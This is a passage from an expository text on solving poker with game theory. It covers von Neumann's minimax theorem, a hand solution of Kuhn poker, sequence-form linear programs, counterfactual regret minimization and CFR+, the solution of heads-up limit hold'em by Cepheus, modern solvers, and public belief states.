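The positions after paper and scissors are also worth zero, so the lookahead gives all three moves the same value and provides no way to find the 40, 40 and 20 split. By these values, choosing rock every time is as good as any other strategy, yet it loses a point per round to an opponent who answers with paper.

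The values were correct only for an opponent who keeps playing the equilibrium. If the first player switches to 50 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 10 per cent scissors, the second player's best reply is always paper, which wins an average of 0.3 per round. Against that reply, the position after rock is worth −1 to the first player, after paper 0, and after scissors 2. The positions and the moves available in them are the same as before, and only the probabilities of reaching them have changed. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) returns to the same example and concludes that an action's value can depend on how likely the player is to choose it.

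Backward induction cannot handle this dependence because it needs its values in advance. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a game that stops early as one whose final values depend on both the position where play stops and the strategy the players used to get there.

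## What counts as the right answer in poker, and can it be computed?

A position in poker has a value only once both players' strategies are specified, so an answer has to include both strategies for the whole game. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), worked out what such an answer looks like and proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.

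### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's idea of a game covered everything from roulette to chess and from baccarat to bridge. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes how he reduced any such game to a table. He defined a strategy as a complete plan for the game, so players can choose their strategies before play starts, without knowing each other's choices. He then replaced the results of chance events, such as the deal, with their average. With two players, the table has one row for each of the first player's strategies, one column for each of the second player's, and an average result in each cell.

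Kuhn drew up this table for his three-card game. He first struck out plans that never do better than some alternative, such as calling a bet with the jack or folding the king, which left eight plans for the first player and four for the second. An opponent who knows which of the eight plans the first player is using can win at least 1/6 of a chip per hand on average. A first player who knows which of the four plans the second player is using can also win at least 1/6. Fixed plans therefore only place the value of the game to the first player between −1/6 and +1/6. Go has no such gap, because a perfect plan for Go loses nothing when the opponent knows it.

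Probabilities close the gap. Let x and y be mixed strategies for the two players, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average result. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left side is the most the first player can secure against an opponent who knows x and replies as well as possible. The right side is the least the second player can limit the first player to when the first player knows y and replies as well as possible. In Kuhn poker both sides equal −1/18. A player with the right probabilities could therefore publish them without losing anything, since an opponent who knows that the player bets a third of the time with a jack still cannot tell whether a particular bet comes from a jack. Schmid quotes von Neumann as later writing that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

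Schmid shows that in two-player zero-sum games the strategies that achieve this common number are exactly the equilibrium strategies. A player who uses one gets at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. If the players alternate seats, that player's average result is at least zero. When there are several equilibrium strategies, each player can use any of them, because any one of the first player's forms an equilibrium with any one of the second player's. These properties do not generally hold in games with three or more players.

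The guarantee sets only a minimum average result, so another strategy may win more against a particular opponent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time earns zero on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would win every round.

### Solving Kuhn poker by hand

Some choices in Kuhn poker are easy. A player with the jack folds to a bet, and a player with the king calls. Kuhn also argued that a first player with the queen may as well check. Against the king, betting loses the same two chips as checking and then calling, and a player with the jack would certainly fold to a bet but might bluff after a check. If the first player checks, a second player with the queen may as well check too, because only a player with the king would call a bet.

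Suppose also that the first player always bets with the king. Four probabilities remain:

- b, that the first player bets with the jack
- c, that the first player, having checked with the queen, calls a bet
- r, that the second player bets with the jack after a check
- s, that the second player calls a bet with the queen

A player will mix two actions only if both earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would always take the better one. Each player's probabilities must therefore make the opponent indifferent. Game theorists call these requirements indifference conditions, and here each one determines one unknown.

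The value of b comes from the second player's decision with the queen. As calculated earlier, calling a bet with the queen beats folding only if b is above 1/3, so calling and folding earn the same when b = 1/3.

The second player's jack fixes c. After a check the first player must have the queen, because a king would have bet. Checking behind loses one chip. Bluffing wins one chip if the queen folds and loses two if it calls, so the condition is

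(1 − c) − 2c = −1, which gives c = 2/3.

The first player's jack fixes s. Checking loses one chip against either card. Betting loses two chips to the king, and against the queen it earns (1 − s) − 2s. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so

½(1 − 3s) + ½(−2) = −1, which gives s = 1/3.

A first player who has checked with a queen and now faces a bet has the same problem as the second player holding a queen, with r in place of b, so r = 1/3.

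| Card | First player | Second player after a check | Second player after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets 1/3 of the time, otherwise checks and folds to a bet | bets 1/3 of the time | folds |
| Queen | checks, then calls a bet 2/3 of the time | checks | calls 1/3 of the time |
| King | bets | bets | calls |

The value follows from the first player's average result with each card. With the jack it is −1. With the queen, calling and folding earn the same, so one can count every bet as a fold. Against the jack the queen then wins a chip two thirds of the time and loses one a third of the time, for an average of 1/3. Against the king it always loses one chip. The average for the queen is −1/3. (Betting with the queen would earn 1 against the jack and −2 against the king, an average of −1/2, so checking is right.) With the king, a bet wins one chip from the jack and 4/3 on average from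 the queen, which makes 7/6. Altogether,

(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18.

The first player loses one chip every 18 hands on average. Kuhn attributed this to being forced to take the initiative. If both cards were face up, the player with the higher card would win one chip every hand and the value of the game would be zero. The first player is therefore at a disadvantage only because the cards are hidden.

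The first player has other equilibrium strategies. Checking with the king wins an average of 4/3 from the jack, which sometimes bluffs into it, and 1 from the queen. That is again 7/6, the same as betting. The first player may therefore bet the king with any probability g from 0 to 1, provided that the other probabilities move with it:

b = g/3 and c = 1/3 + g/3.

The strategy in the table has g = 1. With g = 0, the first player never bets first, and so never bluffs, and calls with the queen a third of the time. All of these strategies secure −1/18, while the second player has only one optimal strategy, the one in the table. Kuhn first solved the game with lotteries over complete plans. He found twelve basic optimal lotteries for the first player, and every other optimal lottery is a mixture of these. The strategy in the table, for instance, comes from following one plan (check the jack,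 call with the queen, bet the king) two thirds of the time and another (bet the jack, fold the queen, bet the king) a third of the time. When Kuhn rewrote all twelve as probabilities for each decision, they fell on the single line that g describes.

The probabilities also depend on the size of the bet. If the bet is half the ante, the first player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack only one time in five. If the bet is twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium without randomness. The first player always checks, then calls a bet only with the king. The second player bets only with the king, and the value of the game is zero.

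### From plans to sequences

Solving the game by hand depended on spotting which choices were obvious. A general method can use von Neumann's table instead, since finding the best probabilities for a table's rows and columns is a standard computation, but the table can be very large. Garrido-Merchán gives a 64 by 64 table for Kuhn poker if redundant plans are kept. With 13 cards in the deck instead of three, each player would have 26 information sets and 2^26 plans, or about 67 million, although the tree would have only 780 endings. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, notes that methods based on the table are therefore extremely slow for all but very small trees, which has limited the practical use of game trees.

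A behaviour strategy is much shorter but harder to optimize. The probability that the first player checks the queen and then calls, for example, is the product of two unknowns, and products of unknowns are much harder to optimize over than sums. Averaging two behaviour strategies decision by decision can also give the wrong result. Schmid gives an example in which a player reaches a position with probability 0.64 under one strategy and 0.04 under another. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them reaches it with probability 0.34, but averaging the probabilities separately at each decision gives 0.25.

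The sequence form avoids this by making the product itself the unknown. A sequence is a list of one player's actions on the way to some point in the tree, together with the information the player had when taking each one. Its weight is the product of the probabilities of those actions. In Kuhn poker the first player has four sequences for each card: check, bet, check then fold, and check then call. With three cards, plus the empty sequence for not having acted yet, that makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. The second player can check or bet after a check, and fold or call after a bet, which also makes 13. With 13 cards in the deck, each player would have 53 sequences, compared with 67 million plans.

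The weights have to be consistent with each other. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set the weights of the possible continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. For the first player's queen, for example,

x(check) + x(bet) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations describe a real strategy. The probability of calling is x(check, call) divided by x(check), which in the equilibrium above is (2/3)/1 = 2/3.

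For a sequence σ of the first player and a sequence τ of the second, let A(σ, τ) be the first player's payoff at the ending they produce, multiplied by the probability of the deal. For example, if the first player checks the queen and then calls after the second player bets the jack, the first player wins two chips. Each deal has probability 1/6, so A(σ, τ) = 1/6 × 2 = 1/3. Kuhn poker has 169 pairs of sequences. Of these, 30 lead to an ending, one for each ending of the tree, and A is zero for the rest. The first player's average result is the sum of x(σ) · A(σ, τ) · y(τ) over all pairs. Once one player's weights are known, this sum is linear in the other player's weights.

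### The linear program

A linear program is a problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves such problems routinely. The first player's program looks for the weights x that do best against the best possible reply. Besides x, it has an unknown v(h) for each information set h of the second player, and one more, v(start), for the beginning of the game. In von Stengel's formulation, written out term by term, the program is:

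Maximize v(start), subject to

- x(σ) ≥ 0 for every sequence σ, and the consistency equations for x
- for every sequence τ of the second player, v(h) ≤ Σ A(σ, τ) · x(σ) + Σ v(h′)

Here h is the information set where the last action of τ takes place, or "start" if τ is empty. The first sum runs over all the first player's sequences, and the second runs over the information sets h′ that the second player may reach next after τ. Each v(h) can be no larger than what the first player gets when the second player chooses the best action at h, so the conditions represent a best-responding opponent.

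The second player acts only once in Kuhn poker, so v(start) is the sum of the six other values. The table gives the conditions for the equilibrium strategy found above. Each entry is the first player's result in eighteenths of a chip per hand, multiplied by the probability that the situation arises.

| Second player's situation | If the second player checks or folds | If the second player bets or calls | Smaller of the two |
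|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Jack, after a bet | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Queen, after a check | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Queen, after a bet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| King, after a check | −5 | −7 | −7 |
| King, after a bet | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The last column adds up to −1, or −1/18 of a chip. The table therefore proves that this strategy loses at most 1/18 of a chip on average, whatever the second player does. It also shows which of the opponent's habits the equilibrium strategy doesn't exploit. For example, a second player who always calls with the queen loses nothing by it, because the two entries in that row are equal.

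The second player has a matching program that minimizes the first player's result. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem directly from this. In 1953 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet belittled von Neumann's achievement, arguing that the theorem followed easily from older results on linear inequalities. Kjeldsen replies that von Neumann's 1928 proof contained no system of linear inequalities and that he recognized the link only gradually in later years. Von Stengel writes that von Neumann and the mathematician George Dantzig noted the connection with linear programming in the late 1940s.

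Several people reached the sequence form independently. Romanovsky (1962) published it first, in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*. English-speaking researchers overlooked this three-page article, printed in a Soviet journal, for decades. Daphne Koller and Megiddo (1992) used sequences for one player and complete plans for the other. Their program could have exponentially many conditions, but their algorithm needed to check only some of them. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) used sequences for both players, which made the whole program small.

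The result applies to any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. The equilibria of such a game are the solutions of a linear program whose size is proportional to the size of the game tree. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so a computer that has the tree can find the value and an equilibrium strategy in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. The method needs perfect recall because every position in an information set must follow the same sequence of the player's own actions. Koller and Megiddo showed that the problem is much harder without it.

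Backward induction in Go also takes time proportional to the size of the tree, since it visits each position once. Relative to tree size, the two kinds of game are therefore not far apart in difficulty, and hidden cards do not make a finite calculation impossible. The trees can still be far too large to write down in both games.

### Which ignorance computing removes

With unlimited computing, a poker player would know a best strategy and the average result it secures. The player would still not know the opponent's cards or who will win the next hand. The outcome of a single hand disappeared from the theory when von Neumann replaced the results of chance with their average. No hand of Kuhn poker ends with a loss of 1/18 of a chip. If both players follow the strategies in the table above, the first player's results have these probabilities:

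| First player's result | Probability |
|---|---|
| wins 2 chips | 5/54 |
| wins 1 chip | 23/54 |
| loses 1 chip | 16/54 |
| loses 2 chips | 10/54 |

The first player wins 28 hands out of 54, slightly more than half, but loses money on average because two-chip losses are more common than two-chip wins. Over 100 hands, the first player expects to lose about 5.6 chips, but the standard deviation is about 13.5 chips, so the first player often finishes ahead.

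Calculation can at most supply probabilities for the opponent's cards. If the first player follows the strategy in the table, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet can work out that the first player has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4. But even a flawless opponent may follow a different strategy. A second player who holds the jack and hears a check would conclude from the table that the first player has the queen, yet another equilibrium strategy, which is just as good for the first player, always checks the king. Solving the game completely does not reveal which strategy the opponent has chosen.

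In Kuhn poker, one can calculate how much the second player loses by not knowing the first player's card. Suppose the second player could secretly see that card, while the first player kept using the strategy in the table. The only useful change would be to call with the queen whenever the first player bluffed with the jack. That situation comes up once in 18 hands, and calling wins two chips instead of losing one. The second player would therefore gain 3/18, or 1/6 of a chip per hand, raising the average win from 1/18 to 2/9 of a chip per hand. A faster computer cannot supply any of that gain, because it depends on knowing the first player's card, which can't be deduced from the rules and the betting.

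A Go player can see the whole position, so unlimited computing would give the best move and that game's final margin if both sides played perfectly from there.

This also changes what counts as a mistake. In Go, a move that turns a won position into a lost one is an error, and enough calculation would prove it from the game record alone. In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the queen and follows the equilibrium folds to two-thirds of bets, and a quarter of those folds give up the pot to a jack, which the queen would have beaten. Those folds are still correct, because a second player who called with the queen more than a third of the time would lose more to a first player who stopped bluffing.

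## How have full-sized poker games been computed?

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear face up in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one, for four betting rounds in total. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of bets. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to all their remaining chips, known as their stack. "Heads-up" means only two people play.

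Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the positions in the heads-up games that programs played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In the first betting round of the limit game, a player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards and face a decision in eight betting situations, which gives 10,608 information sets. Each later round multiplies the count by the possible shared cards and further betting sequences.

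| Heads-up game | Positions | Information sets | Memory needed to solve it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.16 × 10^17 | 3.19 × 10^14 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, $400 stacks, $2 big blind | 1.38 × 10^51 | 1.39 × 10^48 | 2.9 × 10^48 bytes |
| No-limit, $20,000 stacks, $100 big blind | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 1.3 × 10^162 bytes |

The big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets, and players measure stakes in it. Both no-limit games have stacks of 200 big blinds, so they are strategically almost the same game. The second is much larger only because its players have more dollars and can bet any whole number of them. The memory figures are for the algorithm that most researchers now use. In these figures, hands that differ only by a swap of suits count as one hand, which reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169 without losing anything.

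The linear program from Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel's work is much too large for any of these games. Bowling, Burch and colleagues explain in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) that efficient methods for solving it need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after the suits are merged, the square of which is about 1.9 × 10^26. The largest poker game solved with the linear program was Rhode Island hold'em, an invented game with about 4 million information sets, which researchers solved in 2005. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

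### Regret

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that plays a game against itself many times and adjusts both strategies after each round. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have won by taking it instead of the action they chose. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who chooses rock and loses to paper would have tied with paper and won with scissors, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

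Regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret. Actions with negative regret get a probability of zero, and if no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely. In the next round the player therefore picks paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. Suppose the player picks scissors and loses to rock. This adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, bringing the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The player now chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

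An opponent who knew the rule could predict these probabilities and exploit them. When both sides use regret matching against each other, however, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The proof is short. Let x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T be the two players' strategies over T rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages. The players' average regrets, measured against the best single strategy for all the rounds, are

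R₁ = max over x of (1/T) Σ [u(x, y_t) − u(x_t, y_t)]

R₂ = max over y of (1/T) Σ [u(x_t, y_t) − u(x_t, y)].

The terms u(x_t, y_t) cancel when one adds the two lines. The average result is linear in each player's sequence weights, so facing y₁, …, y_T in turn is the same on average as facing ȳ every time. This leaves

R₁ + R₂ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y).

The right side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If both regrets shrink towards zero, so does the exploitability.

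The result does not cover the last strategies, x_T and y_T, which may be poor. In matching pennies, for example, a player could keep switching between always heads and always tails, each of which is easy to beat, while the average probability of heads approaches one half. Neller and Lanctot consider this the most misunderstood point about CFR. In a game with several moves, the averaging must also follow the sequence weights, so CFR weights each round's probabilities at an information set by how likely the player was to reach it in that round.

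### Dividing the regret among information sets

A player could in principle apply regret matching to complete plans, but there are far too many. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has over 10^86 such plans. Instead, CFR keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set.

To do this, it needs a value for each action at an information set I. The counterfactual value of action a there is

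v(I, a) = Σ over positions h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a).

Here u(h, a) is the player's average result if they take action a at position h and everybody then follows their current strategies. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability of reaching h if the player always acted to get there, so it depends only on chance and the opponent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), leaving out the player's own probabilities keeps the regrets changing even at information sets that the player rarely visits. The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the average counterfactual value of the player's actions under their current strategy.

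The first player's decision with a jack in Kuhn poker is an example. In round 1 both players choose every action with probability 1/2. If the first player bets, the opponent folds or calls with equal probability, for an average of −1/2 against either card. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6, so betting has a counterfactual value of −1/6. Checking loses one chip if the opponent checks, and 1.5 on average if the opponent bets, because the first player then folds or calls at random. Checking therefore averages −5/4 against either card and has a counterfactual value of −5/12. Betting has the higher value, so in round 2 the first player always bets with the jack.

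By then the second player has also changed and calls every bet with the queen or the king, so betting with the jack loses two chips every time. The second player also bets with either card after every check, but the first player has learned to fold the jack to that bet and loses only one chip. The table gives the values and totals in twenty-fourths of a chip.

| Round | Probability of betting | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
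|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −4 | −10 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −16 | −8 | 3 | 5 |

In round 3 the first player therefore bets the jack with probability 3/(3 + 5) = 3/8. In equilibrium this probability is between 0 and 1/3.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. Any better plan must gain by acting differently at particular information sets, and the local regrets account for each of those gains. Making every local regret small therefore makes the whole regret small, although no step of the algorithm ever considers a complete plan. They also proved a rate of convergence. After T rounds, a player's average regret is at most

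Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the error may thus take four times as many rounds. In Kuhn poker, the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, so it would take about 11.5 million rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.01 chips.

The formula implies that the rounds CFR needs for a given accuracy grow with the square of the number of information sets, but Zinkevich and colleagues found that in practice they grew only in proportion to the number itself. Their program also saved time by dealing one random set of cards per round instead of going through every deal.

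### Solving a smaller game instead

Even with CFR, full limit hold'em was too large for the computers of 2007. Researchers solved a smaller version and used its solution in the real game, a method called abstraction. Card abstraction puts similar hands into groups, or buckets, and makes the player act the same way with every hand in a bucket. Action abstraction allows only a few bet sizes. Johanson thought a program would gain little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stacks are $20,000.

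Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten buckets in each betting round by their chances of winning, with a bonus for hands whose strength was likely to change as more cards appeared. This left 57 million information sets. In less than 14 days on four processors, CFR found a strategy that an opponent limited to the same buckets could exploit for 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with the 750 thousandths lost by a player who folds every hand.

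Real opponents don't have to use the buckets. Kuhn poker is small enough to work out what a bad grouping costs. Suppose the second player must treat the jack and the queen alike when facing a bet. Folding both every time would let the first player bluff freely, and the best the second player can do is to call with both a third of the time, as in equilibrium with the queen alone. Calling with the jack wastes a chip. If the first player holds the king and bets it, this costs

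1/6 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/18

of a chip per hand, since one deal in six gives the first player the king and the second player the jack. The grouping therefore wipes out the second player's entire advantage in the game.

In limit hold'em the losses were much larger. In 2011 researchers found a fast way to calculate how exploitable a strategy is in the full game. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry in the annual competition, had used forms of CFR since 2007. Bowling and colleagues report that an ideal opponent could have won 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand from its 2007 version and 106 from its 2011 version. Another Alberta program, CFR-BR, used the same buckets as the 2011 version but looked for the strategy within them that was least exploitable in the full game. Its exploitability was 37, so an equilibrium of the smaller game was not the least exploitable strategy the buckets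 allowed.

Using more buckets usually makes the computed strategy harder to exploit. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) tested several ways of grouping hands in a no-limit game with two sets of shared cards. With the best method, going from 20 to 200 buckets cut exploitability by a factor of 27. Sorting hands by a single ranking did badly at every number of buckets, because a hand can be strong with one set of shared cards and weak with the other. However, *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) notes that a finer grouping can sometimes make the resulting strategy easier to exploit.

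### The solution of heads-up limit hold'em

In January 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em without grouping any hands that differ strategically. They called the resulting program Cepheus. The game has fewer positions than checkers, which Schaeffer's team had solved eight years earlier.

They used a faster algorithm called CFR+, which, as Schmid recounts, Tammelin discovered as a hobbyist. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, describe four differences from earlier versions of CFR:

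- After every round, CFR+ resets any negative total regret to zero.
- The two players update their strategies in turn, so the second responds to the first's newest strategy.
- Each round goes through the whole game instead of a random sample of it.
- Later rounds count for more in the average strategy, in proportion to the round number.

Tammelin and colleagues consider the first change the most important. Under ordinary regret matching, a player won't retry an action that did badly for a long time until its negative total has risen above zero. With this change, checking the jack in the Kuhn poker example would start round 2 with a regret of 0 instead of −3. If this were the only change, the regret for checking would be 8 instead of 5 after that round, and the player would bet the jack 3/11 of the time in round 3 instead of 3/8.

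CFR+ has the same proven rate of convergence as CFR but is much faster in practice. On random games with 1,000 choices for each player, CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.0001 in 331 rounds, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) discusses an error in the original proof, which relied on a theorem about players who update simultaneously.

The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. At four bytes per number, the regrets and the average strategy would have filled 262 terabytes. The team reduced this to 10.9 terabytes by rounding the numbers to integers and sorting similar hands next to each other, so that the program could use each value to predict the next and store only the errors. They also split the play after the second betting round into 110,565 parts, which the machines could update separately. Each iteration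 took about 61 minutes. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Bowling and colleagues used the last strategy they computed as the final one, although the theory supported using the average. They also calculated an average strategy but discarded it because it was easier to exploit. No theorem guaranteed that the last strategy would be good, but they did not need one because they could measure how exploitable each strategy was.

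The result also bounds the value of the game. When both sides play perfectly, the dealer, who acts last in every betting round after the first, wins on average between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This proved players' long-held belief that the dealer has an advantage.

Bowling and colleagues wrote "essentially" because the strategy is still very slightly exploitable. To set their standard, they imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best possible reply to Cepheus. This person would play about 61 million hands and win about 60,000 big blinds on average. But luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 39,000 big blinds over that many hands, so Cepheus would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of finishing ahead. A lifetime of play would therefore not be enough to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level,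 that the strategy was imperfect.

The game is also only weakly solved. Bowling and colleagues point out that a strong solution is not well defined in a game like poker, because a position in the middle of a hand has no single value.

Some of Cepheus's strategy surprised experts. As the dealer, it almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first round, even with two aces, while some strong players do so with many hands. As the non-dealer, it plays more weak hands than most people do. In two years of games on a public website, visitors lost to it by an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Among the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, the most successful fifth lost 87 thousandths per hand.

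Matches like these are a poor guide to how close a strategy is to perfect. The 2011 version of Hyperborean lost only 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but an ideal opponent could have won 106 from it. The 2009 version lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did (19 against 23), though an ideal opponent could have won much more from it (441 against 267).

### Poker in 2026

Researchers have kept improving the algorithm. CFR+ does relatively poorly when some actions are very bad mistakes, according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018). For example, suppose a player must choose between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000, and starts by choosing each equally often. The average payoff is −333, so the first two actions get almost equal regrets of 333 and 334, and the player needs about 470 more rounds to stop choosing the payoff of 0. Discounted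 CFR gives early rounds less weight, so the effect of such mistakes fades sooner. One version of it beat CFR+ in every game the paper tested.

Another variant, Predictive CFR+, guesses the next round's regrets before choosing a strategy. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) treats these two as the state of the art. Its program spreads the calculation over many processors, and on a problem from poker's last betting round it reached about one seventh of the exploitability of a well-known open-source solver in the same time. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced Deep CFR, which replaces the large tables of regrets with neural networks. The networks estimate values for similar situations without anyone having to group the hands beforehand. Deep CFR performed about as well as methods that use abstractions designed for poker.

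Nobody fully understands why CFR+ is so fast. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, report that it is often 10 to 100 times faster when the players update in turn. A common explanation is that the second player benefits from seeing the first player's newest strategy, as it would from a good prediction. Li and Huang tested this by giving a predictive algorithm the same information. In a family of small games, its final strategies were typically about 29 times as far from equilibrium as those of the version that updated in turn. The difference was that the predictive algorithm used the information for one round and then discarded it, while CFR+ added it to its running totals.

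Heads-up limit hold'em and smaller games such as Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and Rhode Island hold'em have been solved exactly or almost exactly. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has not been solved in the form people play. Programs such as DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL have beaten professionals at it by recalculating parts of the game during play, and Pluribus has done the same in six-player games. But no one can check these programs' exploitability in the full game the way Bowling's team did for Cepheus. According to *Abstraction Agent* (2026), solving a large game exactly is intractable, so researchers solve a reduced game and measure the resulting loss where they can.

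Commercial programs called solvers now let ordinary players do similar calculations for simplified versions of the game. Players call the resulting strategy "game theory optimal", or GTO, which PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026) defines as a strategy that opponents cannot exploit. Pitt's *More Powerful Than Ever* (2026) reports that the solver GTO Wizard can handle the first betting round with up to nine players and stacks of up to 250 big blinds, and that the user can choose which raise sizes to include. The answer is then an approximate equilibrium of a game with only those sizes, so it may not apply if an opponent bets a different amount.

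Tournament players can also have the solver value chips by their expected share of the prize money. The calculation then depends on the formula that converts chips into money as well as the rules of poker. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy loses the guarantee it has against a single opponent.

GTO Wizard added heads-up pot-limit Omaha (Pitt, 2026, *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*). In this game, each player has more private cards than in Texas hold'em, and the size of the pot limits each bet. Users can also specify an opponent's mistakes in the program and calculate how to exploit them. The resulting strategy works well against those mistakes but may itself be easy to exploit if the opponent plays differently.

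## Can poker be rewritten as a game in which nothing is hidden?

Nobody can solve heads-up no-limit hold'em in advance, so a program has to do much of its calculation during the hand, as Go programs do from the current board position. A Go program can start from that position because both players can see it and it contains everything that matters. An equivalent poker position would have to leave out the hidden cards and still have a definite value. Belief states make this possible by replacing hidden facts with probabilities.

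### Belief states for one player

With one player, the method works without reservation. Suppose a prize lies behind a red door or a blue door with equal probability, and a player who opens the correct door wins 1. The player may first buy hints for 0.1 each, and each hint names the correct door with probability 0.8. The player doesn't know where the prize is but always knows p, the probability that it lies behind the red door. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new value after a hint of "red":

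p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

The first such hint moves p from 0.5 to 0.8, and a hint of "blue" would move it back to 0.5. The player can treat p as the position and each hint as a roll of the dice that leads to a new position with known probability. Backward induction then works as it does in backgammon. Opening a door at once earns 0.5 on average, and buying one hint first earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. At p = 0.8, a second hint would agree with the first with probability 0.68 and raise p to 0.94. Otherwise it would return the player to 0.5, a position worth 0.7. The average is 0.864, or 0.764 after paying for the hint, but opening the red door immediately earns 0.8. The best plan is therefore to buy one hint and follow it.

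The prize is still out of sight, but the calculation no longer refers to it. Every fact it uses is one the player has.

A bet in poker is also a hint about the bettor's cards. The rules make the hint about the doors correct 80 per cent of the time, whereas the reliability of a bet depends on the bettor's strategy. Garrido-Merchán notes that one player's belief about the world state stops being sufficient as soon as a second player acts on something the first can't see. A poker player has to consider the opponent's possible cards and also what the opponent thinks the player holds, because the opponent's replies depend on it. A usable position must therefore describe both hands from a viewpoint that the players share.

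### The referee game

Brown and colleagues illustrate this kind of rewriting with an imaginary card game. Each of two players receives one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In the ordinary version, players look at their own cards. In the modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold. The referee then checks the player's real card and plays an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card.

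At the start, each player considers all 52 cards equally likely, even for their own hand. After each action, both players use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on the announcement and the action. They have heard and seen the same things, so their probabilities match. Neither player ever knows something that the other doesn't, so the modified game has perfect information, with the referee's random choices as chance moves.

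A position in this game is a public belief state, which contains what everybody has seen and 2 × 52 = 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. A move gives the probability of each of three actions for each of the 52 cards the player might hold, which takes 156 numbers. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands, so a position there has 2,652 probabilities, and a move with three possible actions takes 3,978 numbers.

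Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so even a tiny card game has infinitely many positions once rewritten. Brown and colleagues conclude that searching them the way a program searches Go positions would be intractable. For two-player zero-sum games, however, the problem is convex, which roughly means that repeated small improvements can't get stuck at a poor answer. Algorithms such as CFR can therefore handle it.

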